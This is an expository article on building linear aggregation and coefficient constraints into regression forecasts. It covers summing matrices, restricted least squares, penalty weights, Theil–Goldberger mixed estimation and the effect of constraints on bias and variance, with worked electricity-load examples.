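# Linear aggregation constraints in regression forecasting: penalties and constrained empirical risk minimisation

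## Regression forecasts and the linear relations they should satisfy

Many forecasts come in sets that should satisfy a known linear relation. If a grid operator forecasts electricity demand for the north of a country, the south, and the whole country, the northern and southern forecasts should add up to the national one. A relation of this kind between series is called an aggregation constraint. Forecasters also impose linear relations on their models' coefficients, for instance by requiring the weights in an average of several forecasts to sum to one. Econometricians have worked with both kinds of relation for decades. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025) brought them into a single regression framework in *Forecasting time series with constraints*, making the relation part of the function that the forecaster minimises.

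### Forecasting as regression

A regression forecast treats the value of a series at time $t$ as an unknown function of quantities the forecaster already has, plus noise:

$$Y_t = f^\star(X_t) + \varepsilon_t .$$

The vector $X_t$ holds the features. To forecast French national demand in the winter of 2022–2023, Doumèche and colleagues used ten: the load one day and seven days earlier (the lags), the temperature and three smoothed versions of it, the time of year, the day of the week, a holiday marker, and a time stamp. In the simplest case, the only feature is the previous value of the series. Such a regression is autoregressive, and the coefficients on past values are its autoregressive weights.

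In a linear model the forecast is a weighted sum of the features, $f_\theta(X_t) = \theta \cdot X_t$, and the forecaster must find the coefficients $\theta$. The features may be nonlinear functions of the raw data, such as sines and cosines of temperature, because the model only has to be linear in $\theta$.

Choosing $\theta$ requires a measure of forecast error, usually the squared loss, $(Y_t - f_\theta(X_t))^2$. The choice of loss determines what the forecast estimates. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove in *Mathematics of Data Science* that the function with the smallest expected squared loss is the conditional mean of $Y_t$ given the features. Absolute loss leads to the conditional median instead.

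The difference matters when forecasts have to add up, because medians, unlike means, generally do not. Suppose demand at each of two sites is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, independently. Each site has median 0, but the total is at least 10 with probability 0.64, so its median is 10. The two means, 4 and 4, add up to the mean of the total, 8. Other quantiles also generally fail to add up, and the gap can be large in practice. For Australian tourism as a whole, Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, compared the sum of the parts' 95th percentiles with the 95th percentile of the summed distribution. The two typically differed by about 1.6 times the width of the 90% prediction interval.

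Even with means, the regional ones are guaranteed to sum to the national one only when all three are conditional on the same features. If the national model uses only an average temperature and the regional models use local temperatures, the three means are conditional on different information and need not add up, however good each model is.

The expected loss depends on a probability distribution that nobody knows, so the forecaster minimises an average over the $n$ training observations:

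$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(Y_{t_j} - \theta \cdot X_{t_j}\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2 .$$

This is the empirical risk, and fitting the model means minimising it. Bandeira and colleagues use the name only for the average loss, while Doumèche and colleagues also include the penalty. The wider usage is more convenient here because linear relations often enter as penalties.

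The second term above is the ridge penalty, the sum of the squared coefficients times a penalty weight $\lambda \geq 0$. It is a simple example of building a linear relation, here $\theta = 0$, into a regression. When $\lambda = 0$, the relation has no effect on the fit, and as $\lambda \to \infty$, every coefficient goes to zero.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Nobody who uses ridge believes that all the coefficients are zero. The penalty earns its place through its effect on the error of the forecast, which splits into three parts. Let $\hat f$ be the model fitted on a random training sample, and let $\bar f(x)$ be its forecast at the point $x$, averaged over all the training samples that might have occurred. For a new observation $Y$ at $x$,

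$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - \hat f(x))^2\right] = \underbrace{\left(\bar f(x) - f^\star(x)\right)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f(x) - \bar f(x))^2\right]}_{\text{estimation variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} .$$

The left side is the mean squared error. Bias is the gap between the average fitted model and the truth. Estimation variance measures how much the forecast varies across training samples. The noise $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon$, which remains even if the forecaster knows $f^\star$.

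The proof in Bandeira and colleagues adds and subtracts $\bar f(x)$ and expands the square. The cross terms vanish because deviations from an average have mean zero and because the new noise is independent of the training data. In time series, that independence fails when today's noise carries over into tomorrow's. The split into a plain sum is specific to squared loss, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out.

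Suppose a coefficient has a true value of 1, and least squares, the fit without a penalty, estimates it without bias and with variance 1. Its mean squared error is then 1. A ridge penalty strong enough to halve the estimate brings its average to 0.5, which gives a squared bias of 0.25, and reduces the variance to 0.25. The mean squared error falls to 0.5. If the true coefficient is 3, the same penalty gives a squared bias of 2.25 and a mean squared error of 2.5, which is much worse than with no penalty. So penalising departures from a false relation, here that the coefficient is zero, can reduce the error if it adds less squared bias than the variance it removes.

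In *Ridge Regularization*, Hastie (2020) simulated a less artificial case with 100 observations and 54 features. The least-squares coefficients were unbiased but widely scattered, while the ridge coefficients at a well-chosen $\lambda$ were much closer to the true ones and predicted better. The best $\lambda$ depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown, so forecasters choose it by testing candidate values on data held out of the fit.

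### Three relations

Doumèche and colleagues give the standard example of an aggregation constraint. Let $Y_1$ be the electricity load of southern France, $Y_2$ the load of northern France and $Y_3$ the national load. Then

$$Y_3 = Y_1 + Y_2 .$$

Suppose three separate models forecast 24 gigawatts for the south, 31 for the north and 57 for the country. The regional forecasts sum to 55, and the 2-gigawatt gap between this sum and the national forecast is the incoherence of the set.

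Another relation arises when a forecaster has two forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ of the same quantity and publishes a combination $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$. A common rule is

$$w_1 + w_2 = 1 .$$

Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, draw the permitted pairs of weights, which sum to one, as the straight line through (1, 0) and (0, 1). The main argument for this constraint is that it avoids introducing bias. If both forecasts are right on average, their combination averages $w_1 + w_2$ times the mean load, which is correct only when the weights sum to one. If the weights summed to 0.9 and the mean load were 55 gigawatts, the combination would be 5.5 gigawatts too low on average.

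The last relation concerns two cities, A and B. The forecaster predicts tomorrow's demand in each as a multiple of today's, with weight $a_A$ in one city and $a_B$ in the other, and requires

$$a_A = a_B .$$

One weight now has to serve both cities, and the data of both go into estimating it.

Some of these relations are more reliable than others. National load is the sum of the regional loads by definition, whatever the weather or people's behaviour. The recorded data can break this identity only through recording errors, which *CoRe* (2025), a study of penalties for incoherent forecasts, allows for. The equality of the two cities' weights, by contrast, is a guess about how people and firms use electricity. Demand may well persist more from one day to the next in a city with heavy industry than in a city of electrically heated homes. If the guess is wrong and the model enforces it exactly,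 the resulting bias remains however much data is collected. Bandeira and colleagues call this model mismatch. Doumèche and colleagues treat a related assumption, that north and south respond similarly to temperature, as a good but inexact prior, and penalise departures from it without forbidding them.

The rule that combination weights sum to one is a restriction the forecaster chooses. It is not a fact about the data, nor quite a hypothesis about the world, and it is no longer justified when the individual forecasts are biased. If both forecasts are 10% too high, a combination whose weights sum to one is also 10% too high, and the weights would have to sum to about 0.91 to correct the error. The survey *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that Granger and Ramanathan argued in 1984 for dropping the rule and adding a constant to the regression.

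### From outputs to parameters

The load identity ties together the outputs of models: whatever the features turn out to be, the three forecasts must add up. The rule for combination weights and the equality between the cities tie together parameters. In a linear model one can translate an output relation into a parameter relation. Suppose that all three load models use the same features $X$, with coefficient vectors $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$. The incoherence of their forecasts is

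$$\theta_3 \cdot X - \theta_1 \cdot X - \theta_2 \cdot X = (\theta_3 - \theta_1 - \theta_2)\cdot X ,$$

and this is zero for every possible $X$ exactly when $\theta_3 = \theta_1 + \theta_2$. A requirement on infinitely many forecasts has become one equation per coefficient, which the forecaster can impose while fitting.

When the models use different features, requiring their forecasts to satisfy the identity can impose an extra assumption. If each of the three load models is autoregressive with only its own previous value as a feature, the regional forecasts sum to $a_1 Y_{1,t-1} + a_2 Y_{2,t-1}$, and the national forecast is $a_3 (Y_{1,t-1} + Y_{2,t-1})$. These agree for all past loads only if $a_1 = a_2 = a_3$. The identity is true of the loads by definition, but the shared weight is a doubtful assumption that comes from the choice of features. A national model that takes both regional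 lags as separate features can satisfy the identity without this assumption.

### Coherence and the summing matrix

With more than a handful of series it is convenient to collect all the sums in one matrix. The most detailed series, here south and north, are the bottom-level series. The summing matrix $S$ turns them into the full set:

$$\begin{pmatrix} Y_3 \\ Y_1 \\ Y_2 \end{pmatrix} = S \begin{pmatrix} Y_1 \\ Y_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

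The top row of $S$ adds the two regions, and the rows below it copy each region unchanged. Forecasts are coherent when they satisfy the same equation as the data, $\hat y = S\hat b$, where $\hat y$ holds the forecasts of all the series and $\hat b$ holds those of the bottom level. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the definition in this form.

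Larger hierarchies can be written the same way with a larger matrix $S$. The Australian tourism data that Doumèche and colleagues use divide the country into states, zones and 76 regions, and each region's visitors into four purposes of travel. This gives 304 bottom-level series and 415 series in all, so $S$ has 415 rows and 304 columns, and coherent forecasts must satisfy 111 separate equations.

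Organisations want coherent forecasts because different people act on forecasts for different levels of the hierarchy. Li and colleagues describe regional teams that plan operations from local forecasts while a central office plans strategy and allocates resources from a national one. If the local and national forecasts disagree, the plans rest on conflicting predictions. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), which describes a family of open-source forecasting libraries, gives a retail example in which a state forecast that differs from the sum of its store forecasts causes trouble for inventory and revenue planning, however accurate each forecast is on its own.

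Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the errors (forecast minus outcome) of the southern, northern and national forecasts. Since the outcomes add up, the incoherence equals $e_3 - e_1 - e_2$. Perfect forecasts are therefore coherent, and if the incoherence is 2 gigawatts, at least one of the three forecasts is off by two thirds of a gigawatt or more. Zero incoherence implies only that $e_3 = e_1 + e_2$, which can hold however large the errors are.

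*Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting* (2026) notes that naïve forecasts, which repeat the last observed values, are automatically coherent because the observed values add up. These forecasts are often inaccurate, however. In the French load benchmark of Doumèche and colleagues, repeating the previous day's national demand gave a mean absolute percentage error of 5.5%, compared with 1.5% for a regression that they updated as new data came in.

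Coherence also does not determine a unique forecast. Requiring the south and north forecasts to sum to the total imposes one equation on three numbers, so two remain free. Hu and Kang consider two stores with expected demands of 40 and 60, where management fixes the total at 85. Six defensible procedures give six pairs that sum to 85, with the first store's figure ranging from 27.51 to 51.11. When the pairs are used as stock allocations and shortages cost more than surpluses, the worst pair has an expected cost 61.3% above the best.

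The same holds for forecasts adjusted after they are made. Forecasters often make base forecasts for each series separately and then reconcile them, which means adjusting them to be coherent. Minimum-trace reconciliation (MinT) does this with weights from the covariance of the base forecast errors. *The Nixtlaverse* reports one run on 42,840 retail series in which the base forecasts violated the sums. Replacing the upper-level forecasts with sums of the bottom-level forecasts reduced the incoherence to exactly zero and barely changed accuracy.

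## Writing a constraint into the risk: exactly or as a penalty

Reconciliation changes forecasts after the models have been fitted. A forecaster can instead write the aggregation constraint into the empirical risk, so that it affects the fitted coefficients. Doumèche and colleagues give a general form of this risk, with an explicit formula for its minimiser. This form lets the forecaster either enforce the constraint exactly or add a penalty for violating it.

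### The general risk and its minimiser

Let $Y_t$ now be a vector with one entry per series, for example the national, southern and northern loads, and let $\theta$ stack the coefficients of all the series. The risk is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left\lVert \Lambda\left(f_\theta(X_{t_j}) - Y_{t_j}\right)\right\rVert^2 + \lVert M\theta \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a vector.

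The matrix $\Lambda$ multiplies the vector of forecast errors before squaring. If $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix, a one-gigawatt error counts the same in every series. If it is diagonal with entries 1, 2 and 2, squared errors in the two regions count four times as much as national ones.

The matrix $M$ multiplies the coefficients and encodes everything the forecaster believes about them in advance. Setting $M = \sqrt{\lambda}\, I$ gives the ridge penalty. If each load model has a single coefficient, the one-row matrix $M = \sqrt{\lambda}\,(1, -1, -1)$ adds $\lambda(\theta_3 - \theta_1 - \theta_2)^2$ to the risk, which penalises departures from the load identity.

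To find the minimiser, write the model as $f_\theta(X_t) = \Phi_t\theta$. Each row of $\Phi_t$ holds the features of one series, placed in the columns that belong to that series' coefficients, with zeros elsewhere. The risk is then quadratic in $\theta$. Setting its gradient to zero and multiplying by $n/2$ gives

$$\left(\sum_{j} \Phi_{t_j}^\top \Lambda^\top\Lambda\, \Phi_{t_j} + n M^\top M\right)\hat\theta = \sum_{j} \Phi_{t_j}^\top \Lambda^\top\Lambda\, Y_{t_j} .$$

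If $M\theta = 0$ only for $\theta = 0$, then the matrix in brackets, $A$, is invertible, and multiplying both sides by $A^{-1}$ gives the unique minimiser. A small ridge term in $M$ guarantees this. Doumèche and colleagues call the resulting estimator the weak kernel learner, or WeaKL. They also allow complex-valued features, with conjugate transposes in place of transposes.

The computation takes on the order of $\dim(\theta)^3 + \dim(\theta)^2 n$ operations, where $\dim(\theta)$ is the number of coefficients. The first term comes from solving the equations and the second from building $A$, to which every observation contributes. With 1,000 coefficients and 100,000 observations, solving takes about $10^9$ operations and building about $10^{11}$. Doumèche and colleagues report that problems up to this size run in less than ten seconds on a standard graphics processor. The formula gives the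 minimiser directly, whereas training a neural network by gradient descent can stop short of the minimum.

They also point out that 19 of the 30 datasets in the Monash archive, a public collection of forecasting data, have at most 1,000 series and 100,000 observations. This count makes the method look slightly more widely applicable than it is, because the computing time depends on the number of coefficients. A thousand series with ten features each need 10,000 coefficients, and solving the equations then takes a thousand times longer than with 1,000 coefficients.

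### Imposing the relation exactly

The simplest way to enforce a relation is to remove the coefficients that it makes redundant. If the three load models share one feature, the relation $\theta_3 = \theta_1 + \theta_2$ amounts to

$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta_3\\ \theta_1\\ \theta_2\end{pmatrix} = P\theta', \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta' = \begin{pmatrix}\theta_1\\ \theta_2\end{pmatrix} .$$

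Here $P$ is the summing matrix. With several shared features, each 1 in $P$ becomes an identity matrix and each 0 becomes a block of zeros. For the two cities with a common autoregressive weight, $P$ is a column of two ones and $\theta'$ is that single weight.

Since $\Phi_t\theta = (\Phi_t P)\theta'$, the forecaster can reuse the formula for the minimiser with $\Phi_t P$ in place of $\Phi_t$ and $MP$ in place of $M$, and then recover $\hat\theta = P\hat\theta'$. The relation holds for every $\theta'$. There are also fewer coefficients to estimate. With a third fewer, solving the equations takes about 30% of the original time.

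Some relations have a nonzero number on the right-hand side. *Physics-informed machine learning* (Doumèche, 2025) describes a contest to forecast the use of electric-car charging stations in Paris. Each station has three plugs, and each plug is in one of four states, so the numbers of plugs in the four states always sum to 3. In a linear model that uses the same features for all four counts, the four intercepts must then sum to 3, and the four coefficients on any other feature must sum to zero. The forecaster can model three of the counts and set the fourth to 3 minus their sum.

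Econometricians usually reach the same solution by another route, restricted least squares. They write the relations as $R\theta = r$, with one row of $R$ per relation. For the load identity with one shared feature, $R = (1, -1, -1)$ and $r = 0$. Let $X$ stack the feature matrices $\Phi_t$ of all the observations and $y$ stack the observed values. Pollock, in *Restricted Least-Squares Regression*, starts from the Lagrangian

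$$(y - X\theta)^\top(y - X\theta) + 2\mu^\top(R\theta - r) ,$$

in which $\mu$ is a vector of unknown multipliers, one per relation. Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives $\theta = \hat\theta - (X^\top X)^{-1}R^\top\mu$, where $\hat\theta$ is the ordinary least-squares estimate. This must satisfy $R\theta = r$, which determines $\mu = [R(X^\top X)^{-1}R^\top]^{-1}(R\hat\theta - r)$. Substituting it back yields

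$$\hat\theta_R = \hat\theta - (X^\top X)^{-1}R^\top\left[R(X^\top X)^{-1}R^\top\right]^{-1}(R\hat\theta - r) .$$

The last factor is the amount by which the free estimate violates the relations. The factors before it distribute the correction over the coefficients. When the noise is independent with constant variance, $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is proportional to the covariance matrix of $\hat\theta$, so imprecisely estimated coefficients tend to move more.

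Substituting $\theta = P\theta'$ gives the same estimate, because both methods minimise the same sum of squares over the same set of coefficients. The formula also covers the general risk when $A$ replaces $X^\top X$ and the WeaKL solution replaces $\hat\theta$.

For example, suppose three equally precise estimates, from separate samples, are 105 for a total and 60 and 36 for its two parts. The parts sum to 96, so the gap is 9. Here $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix and $R(X^\top X)^{-1}R^\top = 3$, so the formula moves each number by $9/3 = 3$. The total falls to 102 and the parts rise to 63 and 39.

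If the estimate of the total had four times the variance of each part's estimate, the bracket would be $4 + 1 + 1 = 6$. The total would receive most of the correction, falling by 6 to 99, and the parts would rise by 1.5 each, to 61.5 and 37.5.

An exact relation can also supply information that the data lack. Suppose a load model has one marker for public holidays and another for school closures, and the two coincide on every day in the sample. The data then determine only the sum of the two coefficients, and $X^\top X$ has no inverse. Requiring the coefficients to be equal determines both. Pollock's general condition for a unique estimate is that the matrix stacking $X$ on top of $R$ has full column rank. The closed formula above does not apply when $X^\top X$ has no inverse, but substituting $P\theta'$ still works.

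Imposing a relation never improves the fit to the training data. The sum of squared residuals rises by $(R\hat\theta - r)^\top[R(X^\top X)^{-1}R^\top]^{-1}(R\hat\theta - r)$, which is $81/3 = 27$ in the example. *An interpretation and implementation of the Theil–Goldberger ‘mixed’ estimator* (Baum, 2011) uses this increase in an F-test of whether the data contradict the relation. It also faults restricted least squares for making the analyst either treat the relation as certain or discard it.

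### Penalising the distance from the relation

A penalty allows intermediate degrees of belief. Doumèche and colleagues build theirs from the same matrix $P$:

$$C = I - P(P^\top P)^{-1}P^\top .$$

The matrix $P(P^\top P)^{-1}P^\top$ maps any $\theta$ to the nearest vector of the form $P\theta'$, just as least squares maps data to fitted values. Subtracting that vector from $\theta$ leaves $C\theta$, the part of $\theta$ that breaks the relation, and $\lVert C\theta\rVert^2$ is the squared distance from $\theta$ to the set of coefficients that satisfy the relation. The forecaster adds $\lambda\lVert C\theta\rVert^2$ to the risk.

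The penalty requires no new algorithm, because the same closed-form solution applies to the matrix formed by stacking the rows of $\sqrt{\lambda}\,C$ above those of $M$. A second relation adds another block of rows with its own weight.

In the example, it is easier to penalise the squared gap directly. The forecaster looks for a total $y_3$ and parts $y_1$ and $y_2$ that minimise

$$(y_3 - 105)^2 + (y_1 - 60)^2 + (y_2 - 36)^2 + \lambda(y_3 - y_1 - y_2)^2 .$$

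Let $g$ be the gap at the minimum. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $y_3 = 105 - \lambda g$, $y_1 = 60 + \lambda g$ and $y_2 = 36 + \lambda g$. Subtracting the parts from the total gives $g = 9 - 3\lambda g$, and so

$$g = \frac{9}{1 + 3\lambda} .$$

| Penalty weight λ | Total | First part | Second part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 60 | 36 | 9 |
| 1 | 102.75 | 62.25 | 38.25 | 2.25 |
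| 3 | 102.3 | 62.7 | 38.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 102.01 | 62.99 | 38.99 | 0.03 |
| Exact constraint | 102 | 63 | 39 | 0 |

As $\lambda$ grows, the solution moves in a straight line from the free estimates towards the exactly constrained ones, but doesn't reach them at any finite $\lambda$. The same holds for any single relation penalised by $\lambda(R\theta - r)^2$ in the general risk. The penalty divides the original violation by $1 + n\lambda R A^{-1}R^\top$, so the remaining violation is zero only if the original was already zero. At $\lambda = 100$, the numbers in the example add up after rounding to whole units. The exact constraint is still the better choice when the sums must match exactly, for instance because accounting software checks them.

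*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves more generally that if the penalised minimisers approach a limit as the weight goes to infinity, that limit solves the constrained problem, even when the constraints are nonlinear. In least-squares problems, the penalty technique is known as the method of weighting (*Discrete least-squares finite element methods*, 2017).

Replacing an exact constraint with a penalty and a huge $\lambda$ is numerically risky. *Solving discrete constrained problems on de Rham complex* (2021) explains, for discretised differential equations, that very large weights make the equations badly conditioned, so rounding errors grow. In the example, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix to invert is $1 + 3\lambda$ times the smallest. At $\lambda = 10^{12}$, the calculation could lose about 12 of the roughly 16 digits that ordinary computer arithmetic carries. *Efficient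 Computation of Feedback Control for Constrained Systems* (2018) compares the two approaches on a control problem. The penalised solutions converge to the exact one, but the paper favours handling the constraint directly because this avoids guessing how large a weight is sufficient.

When the relation is true, a moderate penalty weight $\lambda$ can bring the estimate close to the exact solution. Fukasawa (2026), in *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints*, explains this through the multiplier $\mu$, which is 3 in the example. For large $\lambda$, the remaining gap is about $\mu/\lambda$, or 0.03 at $\lambda = 100$. Fukasawa shows that, when the loss is an average over $N$ observations, the multiplier shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a smaller $\lambda$ is enough to keep the gap small as $N$ grows.

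The result assumes that the constrained model is correct and, in the least-squares case, that the residuals are normally distributed. Fukasawa adds that normality is unnecessary if the data identify the coefficients without the constraint. If the relation is false, however, the multiplier generally does not vanish, so a moderate penalty and an exact constraint give different answers however large the sample. The choice between them therefore matters most when the relation is doubtful.

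### The penalty as noisy prior information

Econometricians arrived at the same penalty by treating a relation as an extra observation, measured with error. Theil and Goldberger (1961) introduced this method in *On pure and mixed statistical estimation in economics*. They called it mixed estimation because it combines sample data with information from outside the sample. Baum traces a limited version of the idea to a 1953 paper by Durbin.

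In place of $R\theta = r$, the analyst writes

$$r = R\theta + v ,$$

where $v$ is an error with mean zero and, in the simplest case, variance $\tau^2$ for each relation. Suppose the noise in the data has variance $\sigma^2$. Stacking the relations beneath the data and weighting each row by its precision leads to the estimator

$$\hat\theta_{\text{mixed}} = \left(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{R^\top R}{\tau^2}\right)^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2} + \frac{R^\top r}{\tau^2}\right) .$$

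This minimises $\lVert y - X\theta\rVert^2/\sigma^2 + \lVert R\theta - r\rVert^2/\tau^2$. Multiplying by $\sigma^2/n$ turns the first term into the average squared error and the second into a penalty with weight

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2} .$$

Suppose each estimate in the example, where $n = 1$, has a standard error of 3. Then a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$ corresponds to believing that the total and the sum of the parts differ by an amount with standard deviation 3, while $\lambda = 100$ corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3. Because the loss is an average, $\lambda$ should shrink as $n$ grows if the belief $\tau^2$ stays fixed. A forecaster who keeps $\lambda$ fixed while collecting more data is in effect treating the relation as more and more certain.

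*Mixed Estimation* (Mittelhammer, 1983) gives an example using quarterly US data from 1947 to 1955. The least squares estimate was that consumers spent 74.7 cents of each extra dollar of income, with a standard error of 3.3 cents. Suppose a researcher is certain that the true value lies between 60 cents and a dollar, and considers every value in that range equally likely. That prior has a mean of 80 cents and a standard deviation of 11.5 cents. Combining it with the data raises the estimate only to 75.1 cents, because the data are much more precise than the prior.

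A model can also combine exact and noisy relations. *Mixed Estimation of a Complete System of Consumer Demand Equations* (Paulus, 1975) does this with 29 annual observations of Dutch spending on 14 groups of goods. Each extra guilder of spending is divided among the groups, so the shares must sum to one, and Paulus used this identity to eliminate coefficients. He had only educated guesses for the income elasticities, which measure how demand responds to income, and entered them as noisy observations. His guess was 0.2 for bread, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2.0 for household durables, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The guesses reduced what he calls the effective number of unconstrained parameters by about 35%.

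A prior can also be wrong on average, so that $v$ has a nonzero mean. Paulus notes that the mixed estimate is then biased and the usual standard errors understate its uncertainty. He addresses this by letting $\tau^2$ stand for the expected squared departure from the relation, including any systematic part.

Theil proposed a test in 1963 for conflict between prior and data. For a single relation, it divides the squared violation of the free estimate by the combined variance from sampling error and prior noise. In the example with standard errors of 3, sampling error alone gives the gap a variance of $9 + 9 + 9 = 27$. The statistic is therefore at most $81/27 = 3$, below the 5% threshold of 3.84, so a gap of 9 is compatible with a true gap of zero. With standard errors of 1 and no prior noise, the statistic would be 27, strong evidence against the relation.

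The probability interpretation is disputed. Theil and Goldberger imagined an analyst who makes many such guesses over a lifetime, with errors that behave like random draws. Swamy and Mehta objected that a subjective guess is not a random variable. According to Baum, they argued in 1983 that the method's standard errors give a false impression of precision. Mittelhammer responded by specifying a distribution from which the guesses could be drawn, and showed that averaging over the draws is more efficient than using a single one. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to interpret the standard errors, but it matters less in forecasting, where the prior can be judged by whether it improves predictions.

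### Choosing the penalty weight

As with ridge, the forecaster has to choose $\lambda$ on held-out data, because the training error is always smallest at $\lambda = 0$. Doumèche and colleagues choose it by grid search on a validation period, then measure the chosen model's accuracy on a separate test period. One of their experiments uses 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. For time series, the validation period should come after the training period. If the forecaster drew validation days at random, many would fall right next to training days, and the errors would look smaller than they will be in real use.

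The closed-form solution makes the search over $\lambda$ fast, since the sums over the data do not depend on $\lambda$. The forecaster computes them once and then only solves the equations again for each candidate value. With 1,000 coefficients and 100,000 observations, each further value takes about a hundredth of the computation of the first fit. Searching over several penalties at once takes more computation, because ten candidate values for each of four weights make 10,000 combinations.

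A weight chosen this way is reliable only if the validation period resembles the period being forecast. If the north and south of a country respond alike to temperature in a mild winter but not in a cold one, tuning on the mild winter will penalise the difference between their responses too heavily for the cold one. The search also selects for accuracy rather than coherence, so it may well choose a small $\lambda$ for a relation that is true by definition. If the published numbers have to add up, the forecaster should impose the relation exactly and tune only the penalties for relations that are guesses.

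### Why scaling matters

A value of $\lambda$ is meaningful only relative to the units of the loss and the penalty. For example, if the penalty is on the squared difference between two regions' temperature coefficients, measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius multiplies both coefficients by 5/9. The same $\lambda$ then penalises the same disagreement only about 0.31 times as much.

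The effect can be far larger when the coefficients have no units, as in an autoregression. Recording load in megawatts instead of gigawatts multiplies the squared errors by a million but leaves the penalty unchanged, so a penalty weight that was strong before becomes negligible. Doumèche and colleagues rescale all features to the interval from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, which removes their arbitrary units, but the units of the target series still matter.

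Two penalties for the same relation can also differ by a constant factor. In the 105/60/36 example, the squared distance $\lVert C\theta\rVert^2$ is one third of the squared gap. With $\lambda = 1$, the distance penalty leaves a gap of 4.5, and the gap penalty leaves 2.25. Published values of $\lambda$ are therefore comparable only if the penalties, data scales and averaging of the loss all match.

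Exact constraints have no weight to tune, but rescaling the series can still invalidate them. Forecasters often divide each series by its standard deviation before fitting. If the standard deviations are 10 for the total $Y_3$ and 5 and 6 for the parts $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the identity $Y_3 = Y_1 + Y_2$ becomes $10 Z_3 = 5 Z_1 + 6 Z_2$ for the rescaled series. A matrix $P$ that still contained only zeros and ones would enforce a false relation.

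### Shape constraints are a different matter

Doumèche and colleagues call relations between coefficients, such as those above, "learning constraints". They distinguish these from "shape constraints", which limit the kind of function the model can represent. The main example of a shape constraint is the additive model, in which the forecast is the sum of a separate effect for each feature. A load model might add a curve for temperature to a curve for the time of year, so the effect of temperature could not depend on the season.

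This restriction keeps the model small. If the forecaster represents functions as sums of waves, with 21 frequencies per feature, an unrestricted function of ten features needs $21^{10}$ coefficients, more than 16 trillion, while an additive one needs about 210. Another shape constraint in the framework specifies how the effects may change over time, so the model can follow shifts in behaviour.

The framework's two electricity-load benchmarks test these shape constraints, one with an additive model and the other with a model whose effects vary over time. Doumèche and colleagues report better accuracy than established methods. The 1.5% error on French demand mentioned earlier comes from the time-varying model. Both benchmarks forecast a single load series, with no regional forecasts that have to add up to it, so they don't test aggregation constraints.

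## What constraints do to bias, variance and error

The formula for minimising the empirical risk under a linear relation applies whether the relation is true or false. A true relation reduces the variance of the fit without adding bias. A false one can still reduce the error if it is close enough to the truth, and how close it must be depends on how noisy the data are.

### What a true relation saves

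Take a linear model with $p$ coefficients and fixed features, fitted by least squares to $n$ observations whose noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The forecasts $X\theta$ that the model can produce form a $p$-dimensional subspace, and least squares picks the point of this subspace nearest to the data. In other words, it projects the data onto the subspace. The true values $X\theta^\star$ already lie there, so projection leaves them unchanged, and the error of the fitted values is the projection of the noise alone. Each dimension contributes $\sigma^2$ on average, which gives

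$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X(\hat\theta - \theta^\star)\rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n} .$$

If we impose $q$ independent relations $R\theta = r$ that $\theta^\star$ satisfies, the possible forecasts have only $p - q$ dimensions left, and the true values are still among them. The error falls to $\sigma^2(p-q)/n$ by the same argument. The projected noise still averages zero, so the fit remains unbiased.

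Imposing $q$ restrictions moves $q$ dimensions from the fit to the residuals. If the restrictions are true, the residual degrees of freedom rise from $n - p$ to $n - p + q$. *Restricted nonlinear shrinkage of high-dimensional residual covariance matrices in multivariate regressions* (2026) uses this to estimate the noise.

With 20 coefficients, 100 observations and $\sigma^2 = 1$, five true relations reduce the estimation error from 0.20 to 0.15. The mean squared error of a forecast also includes the new observation's noise, so it falls only from 1.20 to 1.15, or about 4%. Relations reduce this error substantially only when the model has many coefficients for the amount of data. Doumèche and colleagues therefore chose 40 coefficients and 80 observations for a simulation meant to show the benefit of constraints. By the formula above, the estimation error is then half the noise variance.

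That figure applies to forecasts at the feature values in the training data. The error is larger at new feature values, and for independent standard normal features it is $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1)$. With 40 coefficients and 80 observations, this adds 103% to the noise variance. Twenty true relations would reduce this to 34%, so the saving is also larger at new points than in-sample.

*Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025), on trials in which each participant receives several treatments in turn, proves that restricted least squares remains unbiased under a true restriction even when some observations are noisier than others. With unequal noise, however, the restriction can increase the variance of an individual coefficient estimate. Suppose two cities have the same temperature coefficient, and separate regressions estimate it with variance 1 in city A and 100 in the noisier city B. If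 the features vary equally in both cities, unweighted least squares with a common coefficient averages the two estimates, giving a variance of $101/4 \approx 25$. The constraint therefore greatly improves the estimate for city B but makes the one for city A worse. Weighting each city's data by the inverse of its noise variance reduces the variance to 0.99, slightly below that of city A's separate estimate.

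### A guarantee for every realisation

Proposition A.3 of Doumèche and colleagues applies to the one sample that the forecaster has, whereas the results so far concern averages over many possible samples. It assumes that $Y_t = f_{\theta^\star}(X_t) + \varepsilon_t$ and that the true coefficients satisfy $C\theta^\star = 0$, but it assumes nothing about the noise, which may be correlated, skewed or full of outliers.

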